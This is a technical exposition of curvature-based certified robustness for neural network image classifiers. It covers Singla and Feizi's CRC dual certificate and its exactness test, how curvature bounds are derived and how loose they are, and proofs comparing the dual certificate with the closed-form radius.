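In the proof, the margin at x(cert) is zero, so the Lagrangian there equals ½‖x(cert) − x0‖². By weak duality, this is at most ½r*², so the distance from x0 to x(cert) is at most r*. The distance is also at least r* because x(cert) is on the boundary, so it must equal r*.

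The test uses only the margin at the final point, so it doesn't require knowing the nearest boundary point beforehand or searching for a closer one afterwards. On a computer the margin is zero only up to a tolerance, so the result is exact up to numerical error.

The theorem does not say for which inputs the test will succeed, but a condition follows from it. Let x* be the nearest boundary point, and suppose that the gradient there is not zero. Every point closer to x0 than x* has a positive margin, so the ball of radius r* around x0 touches the boundary at x* from the positive side. The gradient at x* points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, which at this point of contact is straight back towards x0:

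x0 − x* = η*∇g(x*), where η* = r*/‖∇g(x*)‖.

Moving everything to one side gives x* − x0 + η*∇g(x*) = 0, so the gradient of the Lagrangian with multiplier η* is zero at x*. If η* ≤ 1/K, that Lagrangian is convex and x* minimises it. Then d(η*) = ½r*², and the dual certificate equals the true distance. Written out, the requirement η* ≤ 1/K is

K·r* ≤ ‖∇g(x*)‖.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that the test succeeds with some multiplier η no larger than 1/K. The solution is then a nearest boundary point at which the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero, so η must equal r*/‖∇g(x*)‖, and the same inequality follows. If the inequality is strict, the Lagrangian has only one minimum and there is only one nearest boundary point. (With separate eigenvalue bounds, −m takes the place of K.)

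The condition limits how far the input can be from the boundary relative to how sharply the boundary bends. At x*, the boundary's radius of curvature is at least ‖∇g(x*)‖/K, and the condition requires r* to be no larger than this bound. At greater distances, x* may not be the only nearest boundary point, or may not be nearest at all. If the boundary is a circle, for example, an input at the centre is equally near every point on it, and an input on the far side of the centre from x* is nearest to a point opposite x*.

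For the tanh margin, K is about 0.77 and the gradient at the boundary is 1, so the test succeeds up to a distance of about 1.30. It succeeds at x0 = 1, where the inequality is 0.77 ≤ 1, and fails at x0 = 2, where the left-hand side is 1.54.

The condition is hard to check directly before the optimisation because x* is unknown, but a stricter condition uses the gradient at the input. The gradient norm can fall by at most K per unit of distance, so it is at least b − K·r* at x*. The original condition therefore holds whenever r* ≤ b/(2K). If an attack finds a tie with this rival within a distance of b/(2K), the exactness test will succeed, barring numerical error.

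### What CRC reports when the test fails

If the condition fails, the margin at the inner solution stays positive as η approaches its upper limit, and the bisection converges to that limit. The result is still a valid lower bound, but its size depends on which number one takes as the radius.

The dual certificate is √(2d(η)). Singla and Feizi instead define CRC as ‖x(cert) − x0‖, the distance from the input to the solution. The two are related by

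d(η) = ½‖x(cert) − x0‖² + η g(x(cert)).

The distance and the dual certificate are equal if the test succeeds, because the last term is then zero. If the test fails with a positive margin, the distance omits that term and is smaller than the certificate.

The reported distance from the input to the solution can be much smaller than the dual certificate. For the tanh margin at x0 = 2, the best permitted multiplier is 1.30 and the solution is at x ≈ 1.89. The dual certificate is 1.58, but the distance is only 0.11, far below even the Lipschitz radius of 0.96. If K is a hundred times larger, the dual certificate is 0.16 and the distance is 0.0009. For large K, the distance is about b/K, while the dual certificate shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

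Anyone using CRC can therefore get a larger radius from the same run by evaluating the Lagrangian at the solution, if the inner loop has converged. Singla and Feizi's published average radii are also smaller than those provable with their dual, especially on networks where the test rarely succeeds.

### How often the test succeeded

Singla and Feizi counted successes on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They used fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, and trained networks of each depth with and without a penalty on the curvature bound.

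| Network | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Test succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | none | 98.77% | 2.24% |
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers | none | 98.52% | 0.12% |
| 3 layers | 0.05 | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers | none | 98.22% | 0.01% |
| 4 layers | 0.07 | 95.24% | 19.53% |

The method almost never gives exact results without the penalty. The penalty makes them fairly common but lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point for two-layer networks and three points for four-layer networks. Exact results are less common in deeper networks, even though those networks had larger penalties.

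The K in the condition K·r* ≤ ‖∇g(x*)‖ is the proven bound, which can be much larger than the network's actual curvature. A failed test may therefore mean that the boundary bends too sharply, or only that the bound is loose. Training with the penalty lowers K, but it could also have made success less likely by shrinking the gradient at the boundary or moving the boundary further away. The higher success rates show that the fall in K outweighed any such effects for many images.

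The paper describes the success rates as shares of the 10,000-image MNIST test set, so 0.01% would be one image. The paper also states that its certificates cover 150 randomly chosen, correctly classified images, but the success rates cannot come from that sample, since one image out of 150 would be 0.67%. The sample of 150 presumably applies to the average radii elsewhere in the paper, which would then have more sampling error than the success rates.

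Singla and Feizi published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. The theorem, definition of CRC and success rates are the same as in the first version, from June. The published version adds that finding the worst perturbation is still hard in the worst case for smooth networks, and it limits its claim of exact results to a "significant fraction" of inputs. It also corrects a duplicated row in a table of average radii and adds a short section on convolutional networks.

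### Certifying against every rival class

Singla and Feizi's method targets only the runner-up class by default, so a successful test finds the nearest point where that class ties with the predicted one. A third class may overtake the predicted class closer to the input. The paper's "provably closest adversarial examples" are therefore closest only among those for the runner-up class, and the success rates do not measure how often CRC found the nearest adversarial example across all classes.

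As with the closed form, the certified radius for a prediction is the smallest radius over all rivals, so each MNIST image needs nine optimisations. This smallest radius is exact if the test succeeds for the rival that sets it, even if it fails for the others. The other rivals' radii are at least as large and are lower bounds on the distances to their boundaries, so none of those boundaries can be closer.

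Some of these optimisations may be unnecessary. If CRC has certified a radius of 0.5 against one rival and the closed-form radius against another is 0.8, the second cannot lower the minimum, so there is no need to run CRC on it.

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, defined the certificate as the minimum over all rival classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, they found that this took too much computation and considered only the classes with the ten highest scores. The CIFAR-100 radii are therefore proven only against those classes, and a class with a lower score could have a nearer boundary.

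They also used CRC on only part of the network. The earlier layers formed a convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a small softplus network with one hidden layer turned its output into class scores. CRC certified a radius for the small network. The same radius holds for the original image, because the earlier layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so a perturbation shorter than the radius stays shorter than it when it reaches the small network. A certificate counted only if the gradient at the solution was at most 10⁻⁶. Otherwise, the radius was set to zero.

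This arrangement avoids the need for a curvature bound on a deep network, but the radius is only a lower bound on the image's distance to the decision boundary, even when CRC's test shows that it is exact for the small network. The earlier layers may shrink distances, so an image may have to change by more than r to move their output by r. They may also be unable to produce the nearest boundary point.

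CRC can also certify a whole convolutional network, because the dual needs only valid values of m and M. The original experiments used fully connected networks because the curvature bound depends on the norm of each layer's matrix, which is hard to compute for a convolution. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives an easily computed upper bound on that norm and uses it to apply CRC to a small tanh network with one convolutional layer of five filters.

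## Where does the curvature bound come from, and how loose is it?

The closed-form radius and CRC both take K as an input, and neither can correct a poor value. Singla and Feizi derived K from the network's weights, starting from an exact formula for the Hessian.

### Two-layer networks

In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit i computes zᵢ = aᵢ·x + cᵢ and applies a smooth activation function σ to it. The margin is a weighted sum of the results plus a constant. The weight wᵢ is the predicted class's output weight for that unit minus the rival's. Differentiating the margin twice gives

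∇²g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ σ″(zᵢ) aᵢaᵢᵀ.

The matrix aᵢaᵢᵀ has rank one, so unit i bends the margin only in the direction of aᵢ. The input x affects the Hessian only through σ″(zᵢ), which lies between −0.770 and 0.770 for tanh, between −0.096 and 0.096 for the sigmoid, and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus.

In their Theorem 3, Singla and Feizi bound the Hessian's eigenvalues by setting σ″ to its worst-case limit for every unit at once. For the upper bound, they use the upper limit of σ″ for units with a positive wᵢ and the lower limit for units with a negative wᵢ. This gives a constant matrix P, whose largest eigenvalue is the upper bound M. The opposite choices give a matrix N, whose smallest eigenvalue is the lower bound m. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which is M for P and m for N because P has no negative eigenvalues and N has no positive ones.

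For tanh and the sigmoid, the limits on σ″ are symmetric, so N = −P and using a single K loses nothing. Softplus never bends downwards, so only units with a negative wᵢ can bend the margin downwards. CRC's multiplier for a correctly classified input depends only on m, so CRC benefits from separate bounds if those units contribute little.

Theorem 3 gives the exact maximum if some input can push all the relevant units to their limits at once. Usually the units share input coordinates and no single input can do this, so the bound is larger than the true maximum.

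### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the Hessian has one term for each of them:

∇²g(x) = Σₗ Bₗᵀ diag(fₗ ⊙ σ″(zₗ)) Bₗ.

Here zₗ is the vector of values entering the activation functions of layer l, and Bₗ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to x. The vector fₗ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's outputs, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each term therefore combines how strongly the input affects the layer's units, how sharply their activation functions curve, and how strongly the units affect the margin. With one hidden layer, B₁ is the weight matrix and f₁ is the vector of weights wᵢ, so the formula reduces to the two-layer one.

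In a deeper network Bₗ and fₗ also vary with x, so setting each σ″ to its limit no longer gives a constant matrix. Singla and Feizi bound the size of each factor instead. Let s be the steepest slope of the activation function and h the largest absolute value of its second derivative. The norm ‖Wₗ‖ of a weight matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Theorem 4 then gives

K = h Σₗ Aₗ² Sₗ.

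- Aₗ bounds the norm of Bₗ. It starts at A₁ = ‖W₁‖, and each later value is Aₗ = s‖Wₗ‖Aₗ₋₁.
- Sₗ bounds the largest entry of fₗ. For the last hidden layer it is the largest |wᵢ|. For earlier layers, take the row of absolute values |wᵢ|, multiply it by s|Wⱼ| for each hidden layer j after l, working backwards, and keep the largest entry. The bars around the matrix mean the absolute value of every entry.

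The pair (s, h) is (1, 0.770) for tanh, (0.25, 0.096) for the sigmoid and (1, 0.25) for softplus. Apart from these constants, K depends only on the weights and the two classes, and swapping the classes does not change it. A ten-class network therefore has 45 values of K, all computable without any input.

A small example shows how much the second theorem gives away. Let the margin be

g(x) = tanh(x₁) − 0.25·tanh(2x₂).

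The hidden weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the output weights are 1 and −0.25. In Theorem 3, unit 1 contributes 0.770 × 1 × 1² and unit 2 contributes 0.770 × 0.25 × 2². Both equal 0.770, but they don't add because they act in perpendicular directions, so K ≈ 0.77. This bound is exact because x₁ and x₂ can each reach the value where the corresponding unit bends most sharply.

Theorem 4 gives a bound of 0.770 × 2² × 1 ≈ 3.08, four times as large, because it multiplies the largest hidden stretch, from unit 2, by the largest output weight, from unit 1. At the input (2, 0), where γ ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.50, the looser bound lowers the closed-form radius from 1.06 to 0.64.

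For this reason Singla and Feizi use Theorem 3 for two-layer networks and Theorem 4 only for deeper ones.

### Why the bound grows with depth

The number Aₗ is a product of layer norms, and it overestimates the true stretch whenever successive layers stretch different directions. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has norm 2 and the product is 4, but the two matrices together leave every vector unchanged. With ten such layers in alternation, the product is 1,024 and the true stretch is still 1. Theorem 4 squares this product, giving more than a million.

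The bound also adds up worst cases that cannot happen together. A tanh unit is steepest at zero, where it does not bend, and its slope is only ⅔ where it bends most sharply. The term for a given layer uses the maximum curvature of its units, while the terms for later layers use the maximum slope of those same units. For tanh(tanh(x)), a chain of two units with all weights equal to 1, Theorem 4 gives K ≈ 1.54, while the true maximum curvature is about 1.04.

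Singla and Feizi measured the gap on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. For each pair of label and runner-up class, they took the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at any test image. They averaged these values over pairs with at least 100 images and compared the result with the average of Theorem 4's bound. The networks below were trained adversarially, without a curvature penalty.

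| Network | Largest curvature found at test images | Proven bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | 19 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 2 layers, tanh | 12.8 | 108 | 8 |
| 3 layers, tanh | 134 | 17,768 | 133 |
| 4 layers, tanh | 914 | 37,148,156 | 40,657 |

The true K lies between the two middle columns. Some of the gap may come from higher curvature away from the test images, so the ratios are upper limits on the looseness. The paper also gives a ratio of about 15,418 for a four-layer sigmoid network, presumably trained differently. The measured curvature rises with depth, but far more slowly than the bound.

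A K that is 3,949 times too large shrinks the closed-form radius by at most a factor of 63. The distance that Singla and Feizi report as CRC shrinks more. On sigmoid networks with standard training, its average was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.0045 for four. Penalising K during training narrows the gap to a ratio of about 6 for the four-layer sigmoid network in the table.

### Composing bounds layer by layer

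Entesari and colleagues avoid the Hessian and work with the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of a function with several outputs. Suppose that an inner function u feeds an outer function v, and write D for the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the combined function v(u(x)) is Dv(u(x))·Du(x). When x moves to y, this product can change because Du changes or because Dv changes:

- The change in Du is at most L_Du‖x − y‖, and Dv multiplies it by at most L_v.
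- The input of v moves by at most L_u‖x − y‖, so Dv changes by at most L_Dv·L_u‖x − y‖. Du then multiplies this change by at most L_u.

In ℓ2, the curvature constant of the combination therefore satisfies

L_D(v∘u) ≤ L_Du·L_v + L_Dv·L_u².

The inner function's Lipschitz constant appears squared because u moves the point at which v is evaluated, and u's derivative also multiplies v's derivative. For tanh(tanh(x)), the rule gives 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54, the same value as Theorem 4.

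Applying the rule from the first layer to the last gives an algorithm. Let L_old and K_old be the Lipschitz and curvature constants of all the layers so far, starting at 1 and 0. Each new layer has its own Lipschitz constant L_layer and its own curvature constant C, and the update is

K_new = C·L_old² + L_layer·K_old.

Written out in full, this is again a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the layer's own curvature, the squared Lipschitz constant of everything before it, and the Lipschitz constants of everything after it. This is the same structure as in Theorem 4, so any advantage must come from better estimates of the factors.

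The main improvement is in L_old. Entesari and colleagues compute it with LipLT, an earlier method that uses the fact that common activation functions never slope downwards. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so tanh(z) equals z/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. The linear halves of successive layers multiply into a single matrix, whose norm accounts for one layer's stretching being cancelled by another's. Suppose a tanh layer sits between the two matrices from the earlier example, where one doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the other does the reverse. The product of norms is still 4, LipLT gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. LipLT removes only part of the growth with depth, because the layers after a given layer still contribute to the sum as a product of separate constants.

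For a layer of the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), where φ is the activation function, the simplest of several bounds on the layer's own curvature constant C is the product of the Lipschitz constant of φ′, the norm of G, the norm of W, and the length of W's longest row. Entesari and colleagues also give a bound for ℓ2 that is never looser. They write the entries of the layer's Jacobian as one vector, which has the form of an ordinary network layer with φ′ as its activation function. They then bound the Lipschitz constant of that layer.

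In the two-unit example, G holds the output weights 1 and −0.25. The simple bound gives K ≈ 3.17, slightly looser than Theorem 4. The vector version pairs each output weight with its own unit and gives 1.54, half of Theorem 4's value but still twice the exact one. Whether the compositional method is tighter than Theorem 4 therefore depends on the bound used for each layer.

It does cover more kinds of network than Singla and Feizi's analysis:

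- In a residual network, each layer adds its input, or a linear function of it, to its output. This is the Hx term. It doesn't bend, so it leaves C unchanged, though it can raise the layer's Lipschitz constant.
- For a convolutional layer, power iteration can work with the convolution directly. Theorem 4 needs the equivalent matrix and the absolute values of its entries, and Entesari and colleagues consider this approach too expensive.
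- A network with many outputs needs only one calculation, because the rule bounds the change in the whole Jacobian. The curvature constant of a margin, the difference between two outputs, is then at most √2 times as large.
- The rule also covers ELU, for which φ′ has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Entesari and colleagues compared the two bounds on a six-layer fully connected MNIST network that they trained with a curvature penalty. They computed K both ways and ran the same CRC optimisation with each value, so any difference in the radii came from K alone. The compositional bound gave larger certified radii. They tested only one network, and the penalty had already made its curvature small, so the result does not show how the bounds compare on a network trained without such a penalty.

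How fast K grows with depth also depends on the architecture. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, L_old and L_layer are both 1, so K is the sum of the layers' own curvature constants, with no products of norms. K then grows in proportion to the number of layers, provided that C is similar in each.

Singla and Feizi also prove a curvature bound for smoothed classifiers that does not depend on the network's weights. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's yes-or-no decision at an input with its average over Gaussian noise added to the input. If the noise has standard deviation t in each coordinate, the curvature of this average is at most 1/t², however deep the network is. But the average can only be estimated, by running the network on many noisy copies of the input, so a certificate for the smoothed classifier holds with high probability, not with certainty. Singla and Feizi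 used 100,000 noisy copies per image in their comparison with smoothing.

### Anchored constants

Entesari and colleagues also adapt their composition rule to constants anchored at x0, which the closed form can use but CRC cannot:

K(x0) ≤ L_v·L_Du(x0) + ‖Du(x0)‖·L_Dv(u(x0))·L_u(x0).

A constant followed by a point in brackets is anchored at that point. The norm of the Jacobian at the input replaces one factor of L_u, and it can be computed with a single evaluation of the network. The factor L_v remains global because a perturbation may move the inner function's output to a point where v is steeper.

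For tanh(tanh(x)) at x0 = 2, the inner unit has an anchored curvature constant of about 0.50, an anchored Lipschitz constant of 0.58 and a slope of 0.07. With the global constant of 0.77 for the outer unit's curvature, the rule gives 0.50 + 0.07 × 0.77 × 0.58 ≈ 0.53, about a third of the global bound of 1.54.

Finding these constants for a single activation function is a small geometric problem. The anchored Lipschitz constant of tanh at 2 is the slope of the line that passes through the curve at 2 and is tangent to it at about −0.77. No formula gives the point of tangency, so Entesari and colleagues solve for it numerically on a grid of values and look up the results as needed. A strict proof requires rounding up the values between grid points.

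Anchoring helps most with saturated units, because their inputs are far from zero and they are nearly flat at the anchor. Entesari and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks of several depths and averaged the anchored constants over the test set. They report that anchoring significantly improved both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds.

### Bounds that hold only near the input

Both certificates also hold with a local bound, which restricts both points to a region around x0. For a two-layer network, this takes a small change to Theorem 3. Within distance ρ of the input, zᵢ can move by at most ρ‖aᵢ‖, so σ″ only has to be bounded on the resulting interval for each unit. For example, if a tanh unit has zᵢ = 2 at the input and ‖aᵢ‖ = 1, then zᵢ stays between 1.5 and 2.5 within a distance of 0.5. On that interval, the absolute value of the second derivative is at most 0.33, compared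 with 0.77 globally.

The region's size depends on the radius and the radius depends on K, so Singla and Feizi start with the radius from the global bound and alternate between the two for five rounds. Their average radii for two-layer sigmoid networks on MNIST were:

| Training | Global bound | Local bound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.501 | 0.585 | 17% |
| Adversarial, no curvature penalty | 1.001 | 1.174 | 17% |
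| Adversarial, penalty 0.01 | 1.571 | 1.605 | 2% |
| Adversarial, penalty 0.02 | 1.672 | 1.683 | 0.7% |

For the standard network, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 54.17% to 58.06%. With the penalty, the global bound was nearly as good as the local one.

For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi tried the direct extension of Theorem 4, which uses the largest local slope and the largest local second derivative over all units in all layers. It brought no significant improvement, and they left the results out. This is probably because, among thousands of units, at least one is almost always near its steepest or most sharply bending point, which is enough to bring the maximum back to its global value.

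Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, keep a separate limit for each unit. Their aim is reachability analysis, which computes the outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs, but the same local K would serve for a certificate. They first bound the interval of every unit with existing verification tools. For two-layer networks they then build the matrices of Theorem 3 with each unit's own limits. For deeper networks they start from Singla and Feizi's Hessian formula and change two of its bounds:

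- A local version of LipLT replaces the product of norms Aₗ as the bound on Bₗ.
- Each unit's own curvature limit multiplies its own entry of fₗ before they take the maximum, so a sharply bending unit that hardly affects the margin no longer sets the bound.

The local version of LipLT also needs a different split between the linear part and the remainder. Globally, the best linear part has a slope halfway between the lower and upper slope limits. When the limits differ from unit to unit, this choice can be worse than no split. In a two-unit example from Sharifi and Fazlyab, the bound is 6.22 with no split (the product of norms), 6.56 with the halfway split, 6.09 with half the upper limit, and 5.96 with the best possible split. They use half the upper limit, which they prove is never worse than the product of norms.

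The experiments tested the bounds on random networks with two to eight layers and 32 units per hidden layer. Local LipLT gave tighter bounds than products of norms. It was also much faster than LipSDP, which finds a tighter Lipschitz constant by solving a large convex optimisation problem.

Their experiment on a drone controller with two hidden layers suggests how much the difference matters. A branch-and-bound algorithm split the input region into pieces until its bounds on the output were within 0.01 of each other. It needed 1.67 million pieces with products of norms, 0.93 million with local LipLT and 0.46 million with LipSDP. This is indirect evidence about K, because the Lipschitz method affects the slope bounds in the algorithm as well as the Hessian bounds. The networks are much smaller than image classifiers, and Sharifi and Fazlyab leave adversarial robustness to future work.

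### Bounding how fast the Hessian changes

The higher-order certificate of Entesari and Fazlyab needs a bound J on how much the Hessian can change per unit of distance. Within distance R of the input x0, the curvature is then at most the Hessian's norm at x0 plus J·R. This sum is a local curvature bound K that tightens as R shrinks.

The bound on J comes from another composition rule, obtained by differentiating the chain rule once more. The leading term of this rule contains the cube of the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers, whereas the rule for K contains the square, so a loose Lipschitz constant inflates the bound on J more than the bound on K. The rule for J also adds a term for every unit in the previous layer, so the bound grows with width.

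Let λ be the sharpest downward curvature of the margin at the input, or zero if it does not bend downwards there. By Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, using the Hessian at the input gives a better lower bound on the margin than K alone at distances up to

3(K − λ)/J.

For the margin tanh(x) at x0 = 2, λ is about 0.14 and J is 2, so the limit is about 0.95, which is less than the distance to the decision boundary. The Hessian-based bound on the margin reaches zero at a distance of 1.31 from x0, so it gives a smaller certified radius than the closed form with the global K, which gives 1.49.

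## Which method certifies the larger radius from the same curvature bound?

In ℓ2, with the same curvature bound K, the iterative dual certificate is at least as large as the closed-form radius and at most about 73% larger. The two are almost equal when K is very loose. The dual certificate is √(2d*), where d* is the largest value of d(η) over the permitted multipliers. It is different from the distance between the input and the point that the algorithm returns, which can be much smaller than the closed-form radius.

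Entesari and colleagues contrast their formula with the iterative method of Singla and Feizi but give no inequality between the two radii. The proofs below come from neither paper and use only the curvature inequality and some calculus.

### Why the dual is never smaller

Before Hölder's inequality simplifies its linear term, the quadratic bound on the margin is

g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ − (K/2)‖δ‖².

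Multiply both sides by a multiplier η between 0 and 1/K, and add ½‖δ‖². The left-hand side becomes the Lagrangian:

½‖δ‖² + η g(x0 + δ) ≥ ηγ + η∇g(x0)·δ + ½(1 − ηK)‖δ‖².

This holds for every δ, so d(η), the minimum of the left-hand side, is at least the minimum of the right-hand side. For η below 1/K, the right-hand side is a bowl whose lowest point lies directly against the gradient, at distance s = ηb/(1 − ηK) from the input. Its value there gives

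d(η) ≥ ηγ − η²b²/(2(1 − ηK)).

It remains to choose the best η. The derivative of this lower bound with respect to η simplifies to γ − bs − (K/2)s², which is the quadratic from the closed-form derivation, evaluated at distance s. As η goes from 0 towards 1/K, s grows from 0 without limit, so the derivative starts at γ and crosses zero exactly once, at s = r. The lower bound can also be written as ½s² + η(γ − bs − (K/2)s²), and at s = r the bracket is zero. Its maximum is therefore ½r², and

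d* ≥ ½r², so √(2d*) ≥ r.

If b = 0, the lower bound is just ηγ. Its maximum, at η = 1/K, is γ/K, which again equals ½r².

For γ = 1, b = 1 and K = 4, the closed-form radius is 0.5 and the best multiplier is 1/6. The lower bound is then 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8, which is half of 0.5².

The closed form is thus the dual certificate we get when we know only γ, b and K about the margin. If the margin were the worst-case quadratic, the two methods would give the same radius. CRC certifies a larger radius because it evaluates the actual gradient at other points, where the margin falls less steeply than the worst case allows.

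With several rival classes, the inequality holds for each rival and therefore also for the smallest radius over all of them.

### The closed form as the iterative method before its first step

The same lower bound appears if we stop the inner loop early and correct for it. With η below 1/K, the Lagrangian bends upwards at a rate of at least 1 − ηK in every direction. A standard inequality for such functions limits how far the minimum can lie below the value at any point x:

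d(η) ≥ (Lagrangian at x) − (squared norm of its gradient at x) / (2(1 − ηK)).

At the input x0, the Lagrangian is ηγ and its gradient is η∇g(x0). Substituting these gives exactly the lower bound used in the proof. The closed-form radius is therefore the largest that this inequality can certify before the first optimisation step, and each later step may certify a larger one.

The margin 1 − 2sin(x/2) at x0 = 0 has γ = 1, b = 1 and K = 0.5, and the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.047. The closed form certifies a radius of 0.828. With the multiplier set to 1.209, the best value for this margin, the inequality certifies 0.927 after one update and 1.042 after two.

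This correction also fixes the small unsafe error in CRC when its inner loop does not finish. In their 2022 paper, Singla and Feizi instead set the radius to zero when the optimisation did not finish, although the closed form would have given a positive radius with almost no extra computation.

The correction divides by zero at η = 1/K, which is the best permitted multiplier whenever CRC's exactness test fails with a positive margin. Using a slightly smaller multiplier reduces the certificate only slightly. For the margin 1 − sin x, discussed below, using 99% of the limit lowers the dual certificate from 1.095 to 1.092.

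### When the two radii are equal

If the gradient at the input is not zero, the dual certificate equals the closed-form radius r only when both equal the true distance to the decision boundary. At the multiplier η that gives ½r², the quadratic lower bound on the Lagrangian has a single lowest point, at distance r from the input. The Lagrangian never lies below this bound, so if its minimum d(η) is no larger than ½r², the Lagrangian must equal the bound at that point. The margin there then equals its own quadratic bound, which is zero, so the decision boundary is at distance r.

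So whenever b > 0 and the closed form falls short of the boundary, the dual certificate is strictly larger.

But if the margin's gradient at x0 is zero (b = 0), the dual certificate is √(2γ/K), the same as the closed form, however far away the boundary is. The gradient of the Lagrangian at x0 is then zero for every multiplier η. Since the Lagrangian is convex, x0 minimises it, and d(η) = ηγ. An algorithm that starts at x0 never moves, so it provides no information about the margin anywhere else.

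### How much larger the dual can be

The curvature bound also limits how fast the margin can bend upwards:

g(x0 + δ) ≤ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ + (K/2)‖δ‖².

Repeating the earlier steps with this inequality gives an upper bound on the dual:

d(η) ≤ ηγ − η²b²/(2(1 + ηK)).

The gap between the two methods depends on the ratio τ = 2Kγ/b², which measures how much curvature matters relative to the slope. If τ is at least ¾, the upper bound is largest at η = 1/K, so 2d* is at most 2γ/K − b²/(2K²). Dividing by r² and taking the square root gives

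(dual certificate) / (closed-form radius) ≤ √(τ − ½) / (√(1 + τ) − 1).

The right-hand side peaks at √3 ≈ 1.73, when τ = 1.25. For τ below ¾, the same upper bound on d(η) limits the ratio to 1.55. This limit approaches 1 as τ approaches zero and the margin becomes nearly linear.

| τ = 2Kγ/b² | Most by which the dual certificate can exceed the closed form |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 8 | 37% |
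| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A margin that bends upwards at the full rate K reaches the maximum. For 0.625 − x + x²/2 at x0 = 0, γ is 0.625 and b and K are both 1. The closed form gives 0.5 and the dual 0.866. (This margin never reaches zero, so any radius is valid.)

For deep networks with loose curvature bounds, the iterative method can barely increase the certified radius over the closed form. Singla and Feizi's proven bound for their adversarially trained four-layer sigmoid network averaged 343,582. If γ and b are both 5, for example, τ is about 137,000 and the dual certificate can exceed the closed form by at most 0.3%. The bound for the corresponding two-layer network averaged 72, which raises the limit to 19% for the same γ and b.

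For the deep network, a tighter curvature bound K would increase the certified radius much more than switching to the iterative method. At τ = 100, halving K raises the closed-form radius by 36%, while keeping K and switching methods raises it by at most 10%. The iterative method is most useful for shallow networks and networks trained to have low curvature, for which τ can be moderate.

This limit also applies to certified accuracy. With the same K, the dual can raise certified accuracy at radius ε only by certifying images whose closed-form radius is between 0.58ε and ε, and a test set may have few of them.

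### The dual certificate and the returned distance

The inequality applies to √(2d*) but not to the returned distance, which Singla and Feizi define as CRC. If the exactness test fails, the returned distance can be smaller than the closed-form radius.

The examples are three one-dimensional margins at x0 = 0. Each has γ = 1, and its K equals its exact maximum curvature.

| Margin | K | Closed-form radius | Dual certificate | Returned distance | True distance |
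|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.571 |
| 1 − sin x | 1 | 0.732 | 1.095 | 0.739 | 1.571 |
| 1 − 2sin(x/2) | 0.5 | 0.828 | 1.047 | 1.047 | 1.047 |

For cos x, the input x = 0 is a maximum, so the gradient there is zero. The Lagrangian ½x² + η cos x has its minimum at x = 0 for every η up to 1. At η = 1 the minimum value is 1, which gives a dual certificate of √2 ≈ 1.414. The method returns the input itself, at distance 0, although the same run certifies a radius of √2.

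For the margin **1 − sin x**, the best permitted multiplier is again 1. The inner problem minimises ½x² + 1 − sin x, whose solution satisfies x = cos x, so x ≈ 0.739. The margin there is still about 0.326, so the exactness test fails. The Lagrangian is about 0.600, which gives a dual certificate of √1.199 ≈ 1.095, 50% larger than the closed form. The returned distance, 0.739, is only 1% larger than the closed form.

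Even this small lead depends on a tight K. Any K above 1 is also a valid curvature bound for 1 − sin x. With K = 2, the closed form gives 0.618, the dual gives 0.876, and the returned distance is only 0.450.

The margin 1 − 2sin(x/2) reaches zero at x = π/3 ≈ 1.047, where its slope is −0.866. A multiplier of 1.047/0.866 ≈ 1.209 puts the solution on the boundary, and it is allowed because it is below the limit 1/K = 2. The dual certificate and the returned distance are both exact. The closed form gives 0.828 because it assumes that the margin gets steeper as it falls, whereas this margin flattens out.

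In general, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero at the returned point, so the returned distance is η times the norm of the margin's gradient there. Since η is limited to 1/K, this distance is at most L/K, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. A loose K therefore shrinks this distance faster than it shrinks the other two radii.

By the paper's definition, the published tables contain returned distances, but the sizes of the reported radii suggest that they contain dual certificates instead. The four-layer sigmoid network with standard training had an average radius of 0.0045. If its K was close to the 343,582 of the adversarially trained version, a returned distance of 0.0045 would require a gradient norm of about 1,500. A margin of 10 would then fall to zero within a distance of about 0.007, which is implausibly fragile for a classifier of handwritten digits. A dual certificate of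 0.0045 would require a margin of only about 3.5, since √(2 × 3.5/343,582) ≈ 0.0045.

The calculation is only a rough check because it combines numbers from two differently trained networks. But the averages for the deeper networks look more like dual certificates than returned distances, so anyone reproducing them should confirm which quantity the code outputs.

### What counts as the same curvature bound

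The inequality assumes both methods use the same K, but the closed form can also use a constant anchored at the input, which is often smaller. For tanh(x) at x0 = 2, with the global K of 0.77, the closed form gives a radius of 1.49 and the dual gives 1.58. With the anchored K of 0.50, the closed form gives 1.83, which is larger than the dual's radius.

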